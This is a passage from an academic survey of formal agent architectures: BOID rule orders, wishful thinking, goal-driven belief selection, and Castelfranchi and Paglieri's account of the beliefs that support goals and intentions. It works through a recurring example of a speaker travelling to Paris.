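In most earlier logics, the modeller has to give Ana her goals and remove them when the organisers cancel the talk. The BOID architecture instead works out an agent's goals each time the agent deliberates, using rules of the form "if a, then b". Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, named it after its four components, which hold the agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002) saw the same gap in earlier work. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, they complained that agent models usually included either desires or goals but not both, and so paid little attention to how goals arise from desires.

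### Deriving goals step by step

A rule a → b in the belief component means that if a holds, the agent normally believes b. In the obligation component, it means that if a holds, the agent ought to bring about b. Desire rules work similarly. A rule ⊤ → b has no condition. The intention component holds prior intentions, which the agent formed in earlier rounds of deliberation.

The rules allow exceptions, because the agent skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already concluded. This idea comes from Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, which Thomason later applied to beliefs and desires. Each rule also has a number, and rules with lower numbers go first. The procedure is:

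1. Start with the agent's observations, which no rule can override, and everything that follows logically from them.
2. Find every rule a → b such that a is in the set and ¬b is not.
3. Apply the one with the lowest number, which adds b and its logical consequences to the set.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set, and stop when no rule adds anything new.

The final set is an extension. (The printed definition lets the agent choose the same rule forever, but the accompanying description makes clear that only new conclusions count.) A planning component then looks for actions that would achieve the goals in the extension. The agent acts, updates its components, observes the world again and repeats the procedure.

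Suppose Ana has the belief rule ⊤ → *talk* and the obligation rule *talk* → *paris*, where *paris* means that she is in Paris on Friday. The first rule gives her the belief that the talk is on, and the second then gives her the goal of being in Paris. Because the goal follows from the belief, the modeller does not have to add it separately.

### Orders of priority and kinds of agent

Conflicts can arise within any of the four components, or between any two, three or all four of them, which makes fifteen kinds. An agent's beliefs might conflict if it last saw the porch light on but has since asked its daughter to turn it off. An intention conflicts with a desire when the agent intends to catch a plane but would like a nap.

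The numbers on the rules settle conflicts between components. If all the rules of one component come before all the rules of another, four letters can describe the order. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that begin with beliefs, and they call agents with these orders realistic. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) also classifies agents by how they resolve conflicts.

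| Order | Kind of agent |
|---|---|
| BIOD | Stable and social: intentions come before other motives, and obligations before desires |
| BIDO | Stable and selfish: intentions come before other motives, and desires before obligations |
| BOID, BODI | Social, and willing to give up an intention for an obligation |
| BDIO, BDOI | Selfish, and willing to give up an intention for a desire |

For example, suppose someone intends to go to the cinema but ought to visit his mother. A BIOD agent goes to the cinema, and a BOID agent visits her. The order matters only when rules conflict. If both were possible, even the most selfish agent would adopt the obligation as a goal.

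### The conference hotel

In one example from Broersen and colleagues, an agent intends to go to a conference and ought not to spend too much on it. It can keep to its budget by combining a cheap flight with a good hotel, or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel. It wants a good hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight.

| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief | ⊤ → expensive flight |
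| Belief | within budget → cheap flight and good hotel |
| Belief | within budget → expensive flight and cheap hotel |
| Intention | ⊤ → conference |
| Obligation | conference → within budget |
| Desire | ⊤ → good hotel |

(The published rules pair the hotels with the wrong flights, so this table follows the verbal description.)

Under both BIOD and BIDO, the agent first concludes that it has an expensive flight and then that it will go to the conference. A BIOD agent next applies the obligation and concludes that it will stay within budget. It then returns to its beliefs, where the rule about a cheap flight contradicts its expensive flight, so it applies the other belief rule and concludes that it will stay in a cheap hotel. Its desire for a good hotel contradicts what it has already concluded, so the desire has no effect.

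A BIDO agent applies the desire rule first and adds the good hotel. The published result contains only the conference, the expensive flight and the good hotel. But by the definition, the obligation rule still applies, because nothing in that set contradicts "within budget". The agent therefore concludes that it will take the expensive flight, stay in the good hotel and keep to its budget, which was supposed to be impossible. The two belief rules about the budget can't prevent this, because the conclusion of each contradicts something already in the set.

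These rules work in only one direction. The agent can reason from its budget to a cheap hotel, but not from a good hotel and an expensive flight to going over budget. If the modeller adds the second inference as another belief rule, the agent applies it as soon as it has chosen the good hotel. This blocks the obligation and produces the published result.

Returning to the beliefs after each step lets an agent work out what a goal would involve before adopting the next one. Broersen and colleagues also describe a version that builds several extensions and then selects one, for cases where the order leaves a choice open. In their example, taken from Dignum and others, Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and cannot do both. He also ought to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al seem unreliable, so Al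 has to compare the full consequences of each choice, not just the two tasks. Broersen and colleagues leave how to choose between the resulting extensions to further research. Their suggestions include choosing at random and preferring the extension that satisfies more desires, but they concede that all of them have drawbacks.

### Why beliefs come first

Suppose an agent wants a long vacation, believes it can't get time off work, and believes that without time off it can't take the vacation. If beliefs come first, it concludes that it won't take the vacation, and the desire has no effect. If desires come first, it concludes that it will take the vacation and that it has no time off. Broersen and colleagues call this wishful thinking. The planning component would then try to plan a vacation that the agent has good reason to think impossible.

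A desire can also differ from a belief without any wishful thinking. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives the example of an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green. The belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, so the agent can satisfy the desire by painting the fence. BOID's rules have no operators for time, so the modeller has to include the time in each proposition. If *paris* did not specify Friday, Ana's belief that she is not in Paris would prevent her from adopting the goal of going there.

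Putting beliefs first does not rule out all wishful thinking. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, discuss Thomason's example of an agent that wants decaffeinated coffee. The agent believes that it can have decaf only if the café has some, which the modeller writes as the belief rule *have decaf* → *decaf available*. The rule does not apply until the desire adds *have decaf*. Then, because it wants decaf, the agent concludes that the café has some. This happens under all six realistic orders.

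A desire can also stop an agent from drawing a conclusion it should draw. Suppose Ana wants to arrive rested and, less importantly, wants to take the train. She also has the belief rule *train* → ¬*rested*. The procedure adds *rested* first, then *train*, which nothing in the set contradicts. The belief rule's condition is now met, but its conclusion contradicts *rested*, so the procedure skips the rule. Ana plans to take the train and arrive rested, even though she ranks beliefs above desires. A belief rule can take priority only once its condition is in the set, and by then a desire may already have blocked it.

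The 2005 paper's stricter requirement, a priori realism, excludes this result. For any extension and any subset of the desires applied in it, an agent with only those desires must have an extension in which it applies no belief rules beyond those it applied in the original. If Ana wanted only to take the train, she would conclude that she would not arrive rested. She did not draw this conclusion in the original extension, so that extension is unrealistic. The 2001 procedure therefore does not guarantee a priori realism.

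### Letting goals choose between beliefs

Wishful thinking can also affect belief revision, where consistency alone often doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) argue in *The role of goals in belief selection* that an agent may sometimes use its goals to decide. They define wishful thinking as choosing beliefs based on how desirable they are to imagine instead of on evidence or rational grounds.

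In their example, a politician wants to win re-election and has three relevant beliefs: a liberal policy reduces unemployment, higher public spending reduces unemployment, and lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Someone he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He has to give up either the first belief or the third, and has no evidence favouring either. He would like the first to be true because he is a liberal, but keeping it for that reason would be wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues compare the results of each choice instead:

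| | In fact, only the third belief is true | In fact, only the first belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the third belief | He raises spending and wins | He raises spending and loses |
| He keeps the first belief | He does nothing and loses | He does nothing and loses |

If he cares only about winning, he can't do worse by keeping the third belief, and he may do better. Boella and colleagues place three conditions on this kind of reasoning:

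- Goals may only help select among the sets of beliefs that revision leaves open, when the agent has no other reason to prefer one.
- Which beliefs the agent selects must not affect which are true. Otherwise the comparison resembles a well-known bad argument for disarmament: whether or not there will be a nuclear war, disarming saves money, so a country should disarm. The argument ignores the possibility that disarming makes war more or less likely.
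- The agent should keep as many goals as possible achievable, considering each way the facts might be. It should not prefer a set of beliefs just because more of its desires would already be satisfied if those beliefs were true.

The argument also depends on the downside of trying. If the politician would rather not raise spending, keeping the third belief leaves him worse off when that belief is false. Boella and colleagues reply that keeping it may still be rational if re-election matters more to him than avoiding the spending. But their formal criteria don't clearly separate this reasoning from wishful thinking. Their "wishful thinking" criterion selects the beliefs with the best possible outcome, which in this example include the third belief, the same result as their informal argument.

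If Ana received two equally reliable messages, one confirming the talk and one cancelling it, the same reasoning could lead her to believe that the talk was still on, provided she did not much mind a wasted journey. Her goal of giving the talk and her belief that it was on would then support each other.

### The strike and the cancellation

Suppose Ana has the two rules given earlier, a prior intention ⊤ → *train*, and a belief rule that she will not travel by train if there is a strike. When she observes a strike, she concludes that she will not travel by train and drops that intention. She still concludes that the talk is on and that she is to be in Paris. The planning component therefore receives the goal of being in Paris and can look for a flight, though BOID does not describe how the component searches.

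Suppose first that Ana has not yet stored any intentions when the talk is cancelled. She observes ¬*talk*, which no rule can override, so she can no longer conclude that the talk is on. The condition of the obligation rule no longer holds, so that rule does not give her the goal of being in Paris. If she also has a desire rule that takes her to Paris whenever her friend is there, that rule still applies and she still has the goal. This is the result the test requires, and the modeller does not have to change any motive after the news. If the organisers reinstate the talk, she derives the goal from the obligation rule again.

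The result changes if Ana has already stored the goal as an intention. In the version with several extensions, the agent selects one, which supplies its prior intentions for the next round. An extension contains only conclusions, not the rules that produced them. If Ana stores *paris* as the intention ⊤ → *paris*, that rule has no condition for the cancellation to remove. Nothing conflicts with the intention, so she goes to Paris under all six orders.

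The order matters if Ana also has a desire rule that she stay at home when there is no talk:

| How Ana has stored the goal | BIOD, BIDO, BOID | BODI, BDIO, BDOI |
|---|---|---|
| She has not stored it | stays at home | stays at home |
| ⊤ → *paris* | goes | stays at home |
| *talk* → *paris* | stays at home | stays at home |

Storing the condition along with the goal, as in the last row, seems the best solution. The intention would still override competing desires while the talk was scheduled, and would have no effect once the organisers cancelled it. But the modeller has to decide which conditions to store. If Ana formed the goal because the talk was scheduled and the fare was low, and stored both conditions, a small rise in the fare would end her intention. An agent probably should not store every condition that led to a goal, since Bratman's theatregoer reasonably kept her plan when the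 tickets cost more than she expected.

Pandžić and colleagues add rules for inferring what a purpose requires, in a revised architecture called BOID\*. An agent that wants dinner reasons that it should buy pasta to have dinner, and that it should go to the supermarket to buy pasta. It then forms intentions to go to the supermarket, to buy pasta once it has gone there, and to have dinner once it has bought the pasta. For decaf, the same method yields only an intention to have it if the café has some.

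Ana could similarly reason from giving the talk to being in Paris, and from there to taking the train. But BOID\*'s rule for dropping infeasible intentions doesn't help when the talk is cancelled. The rule removes an intention when the agent firmly believes that something required for it is false. Ana therefore loses her intention to speak if she believes its requirements have failed, but she keeps her intention to take the train because the journey doesn't require the talk.

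Storing the whole extension also fails the tiredness test. Ana believes that she will be tired, but has no desire or obligation to be. Her extension contains her predictions as well as her goals, so if she stores all of it, being tired becomes one of her intentions. To avoid this, she has to store only the conclusions that came from motives.

### What a rule records

Ana and the traveller who goes to Paris for the food can reach the same extension by different rules, since her rule depends on the talk and his on the restaurants. BOID therefore represents the difference between them even before anything is cancelled. The 2005 paper also defines the set of rules applied in an extension, which includes every rule whose condition and conclusion are both in the extension. If Ana has both a talk to give and a friend to see, this set includes both rules and so represents both of her reasons to go.

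However, a rule groups all its conditions together without distinguishing their roles. The modeller could write that Ana ought to be in Paris if the talk is on, trains are running and she can afford the fare. Losing any of these beliefs would then remove the goal, so after a strike she would not even look for a flight. To preserve the goal when the trains stop, the modeller has to put the belief about trains in a rule about the means and leave only the belief about the talk in the rule about the goal. A belief's position can therefore reflect its role, but only if the modeller already knows that role.

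Pandžić and colleagues add that the condition of a BOID rule may be either a fact that prompts an action or a result the agent expects from it. They also object that BOID's priorities do not explain why one reason defeats another. In an example adapted from Horty, someone on the way to meet a friend for lunch sees a drowning child. BOID can rank the rule about helping above the rule about keeping the promise, but it does not record that saving a life matters more. In BOID\*, the agent would help in order to save a life or meet the friend in order not to break a promise, and the modeller ranks these purposes.

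Drawbacks are harder to represent because a fixed order of rules gives no way to add them up. If neither a higher fare nor a tiring journey alone would keep Ana at home, but both together would, the modeller has to write a separate rule for the combination and rank it above the obligation to go. Broersen and colleagues suggest attaching gains and losses to the rules instead, but do not develop the idea.

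## Castelfranchi and Paglieri: the beliefs that support a goal at each stage

In BOID, the modeller has to know what role each belief plays in supporting a goal. Castelfranchi (1996) had begun to classify these roles before BOID appeared. In *Reasons*, he describes the belief structure behind a goal and argues that beliefs determine what happens to the goal at each step, from when it arises until the agent achieves it or gives it up. He also expected this structure to help explain how goals change and how kinds of goals differ. The paper was exploratory and gave no formal account.

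In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) model how a desire becomes an intention. They call the model part of a constructive theory, meaning one that explains how an intention comes about as well as what it is. They describe their analysis as "not formal in itself", though they hoped it would change the formal models. Slides from a talk with the same title (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006) add short definitions that make it possible to compare the model with the logics.

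### The postulate

For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, a goal is a representation of a future state, and its function is to guide the agent's behaviour towards that state. The idea comes from cybernetics. A thermostat, for example, compares the actual temperature with the set temperature and switches the heating on if the room is too cold. A goal in this sense is a particular item in the agent's mind, rather than whatever holds in all the worlds the agent prefers.

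Their central principle, the Postulate of Cognitive Regulation of Action, is that beliefs must support and justify a cognitive agent's goals. Without pertinent beliefs, explicit or implicit, an agent cannot "activate, maintain, decide about, prefer, plan for, or pursue" a goal. A belief can justify a goal in this sense without being true. If Ana has not heard that the organisers have cancelled the talk, her false belief that it is on supports her goal just as well as a true one would. This was not possible in KARO, which tied intentions to knowledge.

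Castelfranchi and Paglieri complain that the belief-desire-intention tradition recognises only two roles for beliefs. Beliefs guide the choice of means, and they regulate commitment, since an agent cannot rationally intend what it believes is impossible or already the case. The criticism fits Cohen and Levesque's fanatically committed agent and Rao and Georgeff's single-minded one. It is less fair to the escape condition and to BOID's rules, which can involve any belief the modeller chooses, though neither classifies beliefs by role.

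### Twelve kinds of supporting belief

In the model, a goal passes through four stages. It becomes active through activation, pursuable through evaluation, chosen through deliberation, and executive (ready for action) through checking. Different beliefs matter at each stage. In the table, a plus means that having the belief supports the goal, and a minus means that not having the belief supports it.

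| Stage | Kind of belief | Sign | Example for Ana's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Triggering | + | An email from Paris has arrived, and such emails always make her want to go |
| Activation | Conditional | + | The talk is scheduled |
| Evaluation | Satisfaction | − | She is already in Paris |
| Evaluation | Self-realization | − | She will be there on Friday without having to do anything |
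| Evaluation | Impossibility | − | Nothing can get her there by Friday |
| Deliberation | Cost | − | The journey will take more money or energy than she can spare |
| Deliberation | Incompatibility | − | She cannot pay for both the journey and a new laptop |
| Deliberation | Value | + | The talk matters more to her than the laptop |
| Deliberation | Urgency | + | The talk is on Friday, and the laptop can wait |
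| Checking | Incompetence | − | She is too ill to travel |
| Checking | Lack of conditions | − | No trains are running |
| Checking | Means-end | + | The train will take her to Paris |

Triggering and conditional beliefs activate goals in different ways. A triggering belief activates a goal through an association the agent already has, as when the email awakens Ana's wish to see Paris. She can then forget the email and still have the wish. A conditional belief activates a goal that itself has a condition, as when Ana wants to be in Paris *if* the talk takes place. That goal should end if she stops believing that the talk will take place. The postulate requires beliefs for maintaining a goal as well as for activating it, but the classification does not specify which motivating beliefs have to last.

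Self-realization beliefs cover Thomason's case of Alex and the beer, but not Dudley's confidence that Little Nell will be safe, because that confidence depends on his own plan. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) makes the distinction explicit by describing a self-realizing goal as one that another agent achieves. If nobody else will achieve the goal, it is up to the agent who has it. Herzig and Lorini built much the same belief into their revised definition of intention.

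Goals can be incompatible in three ways. Ana cannot be both in Paris and at her sister's house at noon on Friday, since no world contains both. She could both make the journey and buy the laptop, but they require the same money. Taking the train and taking the plane are two means to the same end, so she needs only one. An agent settles such conflicts using beliefs about each goal's value and urgency. Urgency concerns when a goal will expire, so an agent may choose the less valuable of two goals if only that one cannot wait.

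Beliefs about incompetence and lack of conditions concern what KARO calls ability and opportunity. But KARO required Ana to know that she had both, while here it is enough that she does not believe she lacks either.

### Support from a belief the agent lacks

Five of the twelve kinds of belief support a goal by their presence, and seven by their absence. Suppose Ana has never considered whether she can reach Paris by Friday. She does not believe it is impossible, so the goal passes evaluation. But she does not believe it is possible either, so the goal would fail a test that required this belief. If ◇p means "p is possible", the model's condition is ¬B¬◇p, and the stricter one is B◇p. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, the stricter condition implies the model's, but not the reverse. Rao and Georgeff's strong realism imposes the stricter condition.

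When an agent becomes unsure, what happens to a goal depends on whether it is supported by the presence of a belief or by the absence of the contrary belief. After a rumour of a strike, Ana does not believe that trains are running, but she does not believe that they have stopped either, so her goal of taking one keeps its support. If she then hears a rumour that the organisers may cancel the talk, she no longer believes that it will take place. Her goal needed that belief, so the model, taken literally, makes the goal lapse. That seems too quick, since most people would keep their ticket and write to the organisers. Either some conditional goals need only the absence of the contrary belief, or the model needs degrees of belief.

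Support by absence suits agents who cannot review everything that might go wrong. Castelfranchi gives the example of walking to his office, when he assumes that the floor will hold him but has no reason to think about it. The assumption becomes more secure if the walk goes well, and he discovers that he had been making it if the floor gives way.

This form of support fits less well with the postulate, which equates supporting beliefs with reasons, because lacking a belief is not the same as having a reason. If an agent had no beliefs, all its active goals would pass evaluation, because it would not believe any of them achieved, self-realizing or impossible. The postulate therefore depends mainly on the beliefs with a plus sign, especially the motivating ones.

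### The definitions

Paglieri and Castelfranchi define each type of goal from the one before, and intentions from goals and beliefs. Here p is an outcome and A an action:

| Attitude | Definition |
|---|---|
| Active goal | GOAL(p) |
| Pursuable goal | P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(p), and no assessment belief about p |
| Chosen goal | C-GOAL(p) = P-GOAL(p), no cost belief that prevents pursuing p, and either no incompatibility belief about p or no goal r preferred to p |
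| Executive goal | E-GOAL(p) = C-GOAL(p), and no precondition belief about p |
| Future-directed intention | FDI(p) if and only if C-GOAL(p) ∧ C-GOAL(A) ∧ B(A is a means to p) |
| Present-directed intention | PDI(p) if and only if C-GOAL(p) ∧ E-GOAL(A) ∧ B(A is a means to p) |

Assessment beliefs concern a goal's satisfaction, self-realization and impossibility. An intention always has two parts, an intended outcome and an action the agent intends to take to achieve it. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued similarly in 1967 that to intend *that* something be the case is roughly to intend *to do* what is necessary to bring it about. On Monday, Ana has a future-directed intention to be in Paris, with taking the train as her chosen action. The intention becomes present-directed on Thursday, when nothing she believes stands in the way of boarding. These definitions, unlike Cohen and Levesque's,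 concern only the agent's present state.

The definitions leave out much of the classification. The most important omission is that GOAL(p), at the top of the table, has no definition. No formula mentions triggering or conditional beliefs, so Ana and the traveller who goes to Paris for the food can satisfy exactly the same formulas, even though different beliefs motivate them in the informal model.

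A modeller could repair this by requiring the agent to have, for every active goal, a belief that motivates it. But "motivates" would then be a new basic relation, and the logic would need laws for it. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this approach, and its vocabulary can record which beliefs motivated a desire. Others have used arguments to formalise the four stages, as in a contribution to the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016).

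The phrase "no precondition belief" also needs interpretation. Read literally, it would rule out Ana's belief that the train goes to Paris, because the classification puts means-end beliefs among the precondition beliefs. It must refer only to beliefs about incompetence and missing conditions. The definition of a chosen goal also does not specify how high a cost must be to prevent pursuit, or whether a more valuable goal justifies a higher cost. Value and urgency matter in this definition only when goals conflict.

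### The strike, the cancellation and the tiring journey

The informal model handles all three tests well. The formulas alone handle two of them.

| Test | Informal model | Formulas alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Ana gives up the train and keeps the goal of being in Paris | The same |
| Cancellation | The goal of being in Paris lapses unless something else motivates it | The goal stays until the modeller removes GOAL(*paris*) |
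| Tiredness | Nothing motivates being tired, and the tiredness counts as a cost | She does not intend it unless the modeller makes it an active goal |

The effect of the strike depends on how long it lasts. If Ana learns that it will end on Thursday afternoon, she believes only that a condition is missing for now. Taking the train is still a chosen goal, so she keeps her future-directed intention but cannot yet have the present-directed one. Castelfranchi calls such an intention "in agenda", waiting for time, money, skill or some other condition. If she learns that no trains will run before Friday, she believes that arriving by train in time is impossible. The goal is then not even pursuable, and she has to give it up.

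Her goal of being in Paris survives the longer strike, since she can still fly. It is less clear whether she still *intends* to be there, because the definition of intention requires a chosen action. Paglieri and Castelfranchi allow that action to be unspecified, so while she looks for a flight it can be "whatever will get me there" instead of taking the train, much as in Bratman's partial plans. But she must then believe that some unspecified action is a means to being in Paris, which is close to the positive belief that she can get there. Evaluation did not require that belief.

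In the informal model, Ana loses the belief that activated her goal when the organisers cancel the talk. Every later type of goal includes the earlier ones, so when *paris* stops being an active goal, it also stops being a pursuable, chosen or executive one. Taking the train is a separate goal, and no formula makes it depend on *paris*. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, states that the value of a means derives from the value of its end, so the journey should become worthless. But even a worthless goal meets the definition of a chosen goal if Ana has the resources for it and it conflicts with nothing.

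The same talk by Castelfranchi has a formula that suits Ana's promise better because it includes the motivating belief. An agent adopts another's goal when it comes to have the goal because it believes the other has it. The adopted goal is relative to this belief, as a persistent goal is relative to an escape condition in Cohen and Levesque. Castelfranchi adds that the agent has the goal "since and until" the other does, which is stronger than an escape condition. If Ana wants to speak only because she believes the organisers want her to, she must drop the goal when she learns that they no longer do.

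If Ana also has a friend in Paris, the model can represent two conditional beliefs, one about the talk and one about the friend. It doesn't specify how they combine, and there are several possibilities:

- Seeing her friend would be reason enough to go. She then goes even without the talk.
- Seeing her friend is a welcome extra. She then stays at home if the organisers cancel.
- The talk gave her the idea, but she would not make such a tiring journey unless she could see her friend as well. If the friend leaves town, she stays at home even though the talk is on.

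Castelfranchi describes outcomes of the last kind as additional motivating goals. They did not prompt the agent to start planning, but the agent would not go ahead without them. Ana's belief about her friend has the same label in all three cases under the four-stage classification, so predicting what she does also requires knowing which sets of beliefs are sufficient and which beliefs are necessary.

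In this model, unlike in most of the logics, Ana's belief that the journey will tire her counts against going. If she expected to be exhausted, she might not choose the goal at all. No belief activates a goal of being tired, so she does not intend to be. The explanation also covers side effects she would welcome. If she expects to finish a novel on the train but would have gone anyway, finishing it is a positive result that did not motivate her. This works as long as GOAL is not closed under consequence. The definitions leave the logic of GOAL open, and a modeller who interpreted it as truth in all preferred worlds would bring the side-effect problem back.

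### Are intentions compounds?

Bratman describes intentions as "distinctive states of mind, on a par with beliefs and desires". Paglieri and Castelfranchi agree that intentions are distinctive but deny that they are basic. They compare intentions in Bratman's account to atoms, and intentions in their own account to molecules built from goals and beliefs. They still regard intentions as real, since a molecule is as real as its atoms and has properties that the atoms lack.

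Castelfranchi and Paglieri also reverse Bratman's claim that plans are intentions writ large, arguing that intentions are plans writ small because every intention already joins an end to a means. They take goals, not intentions, to be the building blocks of plans, since people can plan before they have chosen anything.

Castelfranchi and Paglieri's best argument for treating an intention as a compound of a goal and beliefs is that this explains constraints that would otherwise need separate rules. If intention is a basic state, a theory has to add the requirement that nobody intend what they believe impossible, and another requirement for each further way in which intentions depend on beliefs. If an intention is a compound, an agent who believes the outcome impossible lacks one of its ingredients and so cannot have the intention. The compound account also shows what desires and intentions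 have in common, how a desire becomes an intention, and which beliefs could undo the intention.

The best argument for Bratman's side concerns choosing between equally good options. Suppose Ana finds the train and the plane equally good. She believes that having both would be superfluous, so the two goals are incompatible. But she prefers neither, so neither has a preferred rival, and by the definition both are chosen goals before she has made up her mind. She also believes that each would get her to Paris, so under the formulas she already has an intention that includes each action. Bratman used ties of this kind to argue that beliefs and desires together are not enough to make an intention.

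The problem arises even without ties. Suppose Ana would quite like to visit a jazz club after her talk and to walk there. Both are possible, would take little money or effort, and conflict with nothing else. Both goals pass every test, so by the definitions she intends to go, even if she is still wondering whether to. The formulas describe goals that none of the agent's beliefs rule out, and an agent can have such a goal without having decided to pursue it.

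In 2022 Castelfranchi listed eight features of an intention, including having decided to pursue the goal and being committed to it, which he calls "a mortgage on our future decisions". With these features, Ana no longer counts as intending to visit the jazz club, but decision and commitment now need to be analysed too. He suggests that intending might involve a second goal, about having the first. Intention could then still be explained in terms of beliefs and goals, but the second goal would presumably also have to be one the agent had settled on, not just a wish.

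The 2006 talk claims that a constructive theory also accounts for the stability of intentions. But the definitions do not mention time, and the slides list commitment, inertia, and the connection between belief change and the revision of intentions as future work. The theory is much better than Bratman's at identifying the beliefs that an intention depends on, but it does not yet have a convincing substitute for his idea of settling on a plan.

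### Difficulties the authors concede

Paglieri and Castelfranchi ask whether the order of the stages is correct, since people sometimes plan before they deliberate. Ana cannot judge whether the journey costs too much until she has thought of a way to travel, so she needs a means-end belief well before the checking stage. The definition of a future-directed intention also departs from the order, because it requires a means-end belief but only chosen goals. Paglieri and Castelfranchi suggest that the stages may present parallel processes as a sequence. The definitions could still be correct in that case, because they only require certain conditions to be true together, regardless of which the agent checked first.

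They also leave open whether these beliefs are explicit or implicit. Castelfranchi's assumption about the floor might not even have the form of a sentence, since people may hold such assumptions as know-how or as an expected sensation. The more freely a theorist can attribute implicit beliefs, the harder it is to test the postulate. If having a goal were enough evidence of a supporting belief, no observation could count against the claim that every goal has one.

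Emotions raise a more direct difficulty, because they may activate goals without any motivating belief. Ana might hear a song and suddenly long to be in Paris. She may implicitly believe that Paris would make her happy, but the feeling may well come first. Castelfranchi describes how fear can lead someone to believe that there is danger, which then increases the fear, as in a panic attack. He treats conditioned behaviour separately. A person may act as if pursuing a reward because earlier rewards have reinforced the action, without having the reward as a goal. Habits are therefore not counterexamples to the postulate, but goals activated by a feeling could still be.

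It is an open question whether the model needs value beliefs or could use preferences instead. If Ana believes that the talk is worth more than the laptop, someone can argue with her, and she may change her mind when she learns that nobody will attend. A bare preference is harder to argue against. In 2011 Castelfranchi argued that the value of a goal often does not come from beliefs, because needs and emotions can change its weight directly, and in 2022 he described that value as partly reasoned and partly felt. These views are hard to reconcile with the postulate's claim that an agent cannot even *prefer* a goal without pertinent beliefs. The postulate is more plausible as an account of goals that people have for reasons, such as Ana's.

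Goals can also influence beliefs. Boella's politician used his goals to choose between beliefs when the evidence was inconclusive. Castelfranchi describes a less deliberate version, in which a successful action makes the beliefs behind it more credible and the goal itself more valuable. He cites Pascal's advice that people who cannot reason themselves into a belief should act as if they held it until they do. A goal can therefore help produce the beliefs that support it, but the four stages include this only as feedback after the action.

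### The restatement of 2014

In *Intentions in the Light of Goals* (2014), Castelfranchi again argues that a theory of intention has to rest on a theory of goals. He holds that agents form and carry out intentions on the basis of specific sets of beliefs, including predictions, evaluations, estimates of cost, and beliefs about competence and responsibility. But he no longer assumes that the process begins with a desire. The 2006 talk equated active goals with desires, whereas the 2014 paper treats desires as only one kind of goal. In 2022 he explained that desires arise within the agent and are usually pleasant, while duties come from other people. Ana can therefore intend to keep her promise without having looked forward to the trip.

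The 2014 paper also uses the two parts of an intention to distinguish two kinds of failure. If Ana fails to take the train, she was mistaken about her abilities or about conditions at the station, whereas if she takes it and still doesn't reach Paris in time, she was mistaken in believing that the train would get her there in time. She can use this distinction to decide where to look for the mistake before she tries again, which Paglieri and Castelfranchi had called plan diagnosis.

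The paper also separates intention from will. Castelfranchi later described will as a person's power to influence herself, as when Ana makes herself get up for an early train that she already intends to take. His 2022 list also sets a stricter condition on ability than the 2006 table. The agent must believe that it can do what is needed and that the necessary conditions hold or will hold, or at least that it will be in a position to try. After the rumour of a strike, Ana may not be able to believe that the train will run, but she can still believe that she will be able to go to the station and try, which is enough for her to keep her intention.

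## Arguments, degrees and explicit links: recording why a goal is held

The four-stage model has no formula for what makes a goal active. One way to add this is to treat a goal as the conclusion of an argument whose premises are the agent's beliefs and desires. A belief then supports a goal when it is a premise of an argument for that goal, and losing the belief matters when the loss undermines the argument. Other researchers have assigned degrees to beliefs and goals, or recorded the links between them as data.

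### Reasons that exclude other reasons

*Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) defines a reason as a pair of a finite set of premises and a conclusion. A conclusive reason entails its conclusion, while a prima facie reason only creates a presumption in favour of it, which further information can defeat. Reasons for goals are usually prima facie. For example, wanting an ice cream is a prima facie reason to adopt the goal of buying one.

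A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. A friend's statement that she painted it white rebuts this reason. The discovery that a red lamp is shining on the wall undercuts it, because the wall would look red whether it was red or white. The philosopher John Pollock defined an undercutting defeater as a reason to deny that the premises would be true only if the conclusion were. This definition suits evidence better than motivation, since a desire is not a sign of what the agent should do in the way that a red appearance is a sign of a red wall.

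In the paper's main example, a man wants to invest in Impressionist painting. This gives him a prima facie reason to fly to Paris next weekend and contact a dealer, but he has promised to spend the weekend at the beach with his family. The paper treats the promise as an exclusionary reason (a notion from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz), meaning a reason not to adopt a goal on the basis of some other reason. On this analysis, the promise undercuts the link between wanting a painting and flying to Paris, so it prevails however much he wants the painting.

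The paper therefore compares reasons by order first and by strength only when their order is the same. A reason can have a higher order because its goal is important or urgent, or because the goal is part of a plan the agent already intends. An intended plan thus gives the agent an exclusionary reason to ignore incompatible goals, which is close to the screening role Bratman gave to intentions. The paper does not explain what it takes for a plan to become intended.

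In a variant of the example, the man learns that the paintings will be very cheap, and this may be enough for him to break or renegotiate the promise. But a low price would normally just strengthen his reason to make the trip, and strengthening a reason that the promise has excluded should make no difference. To get the result, the modeller has to treat the price as a higher-order reason against keeping the promise. No rule determines when a fact should be treated this way, and if any large enough benefit qualifies, excluding a reason becomes hard to distinguish from outweighing it.

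In another variant, the whole family goes to Paris instead of to the beach. According to the paper, the filtering mechanism generates this new goal, but the mechanism as defined only selects among goals supplied from elsewhere.

The definition of defeat has two further problems. Between reasons of the same order, one defeats another if it is *at least* as strong, so two equally strong reasons defeat each other and the agent cannot adopt either goal. Buridan's ass, for example, could not choose either pile of hay, although the paper's filtering rule would let it choose either one over the other. The definition also lets a defeated reason defeat others. The accompanying text corrects this by adding that an exclusionary reason excludes others only if it is undefeated.

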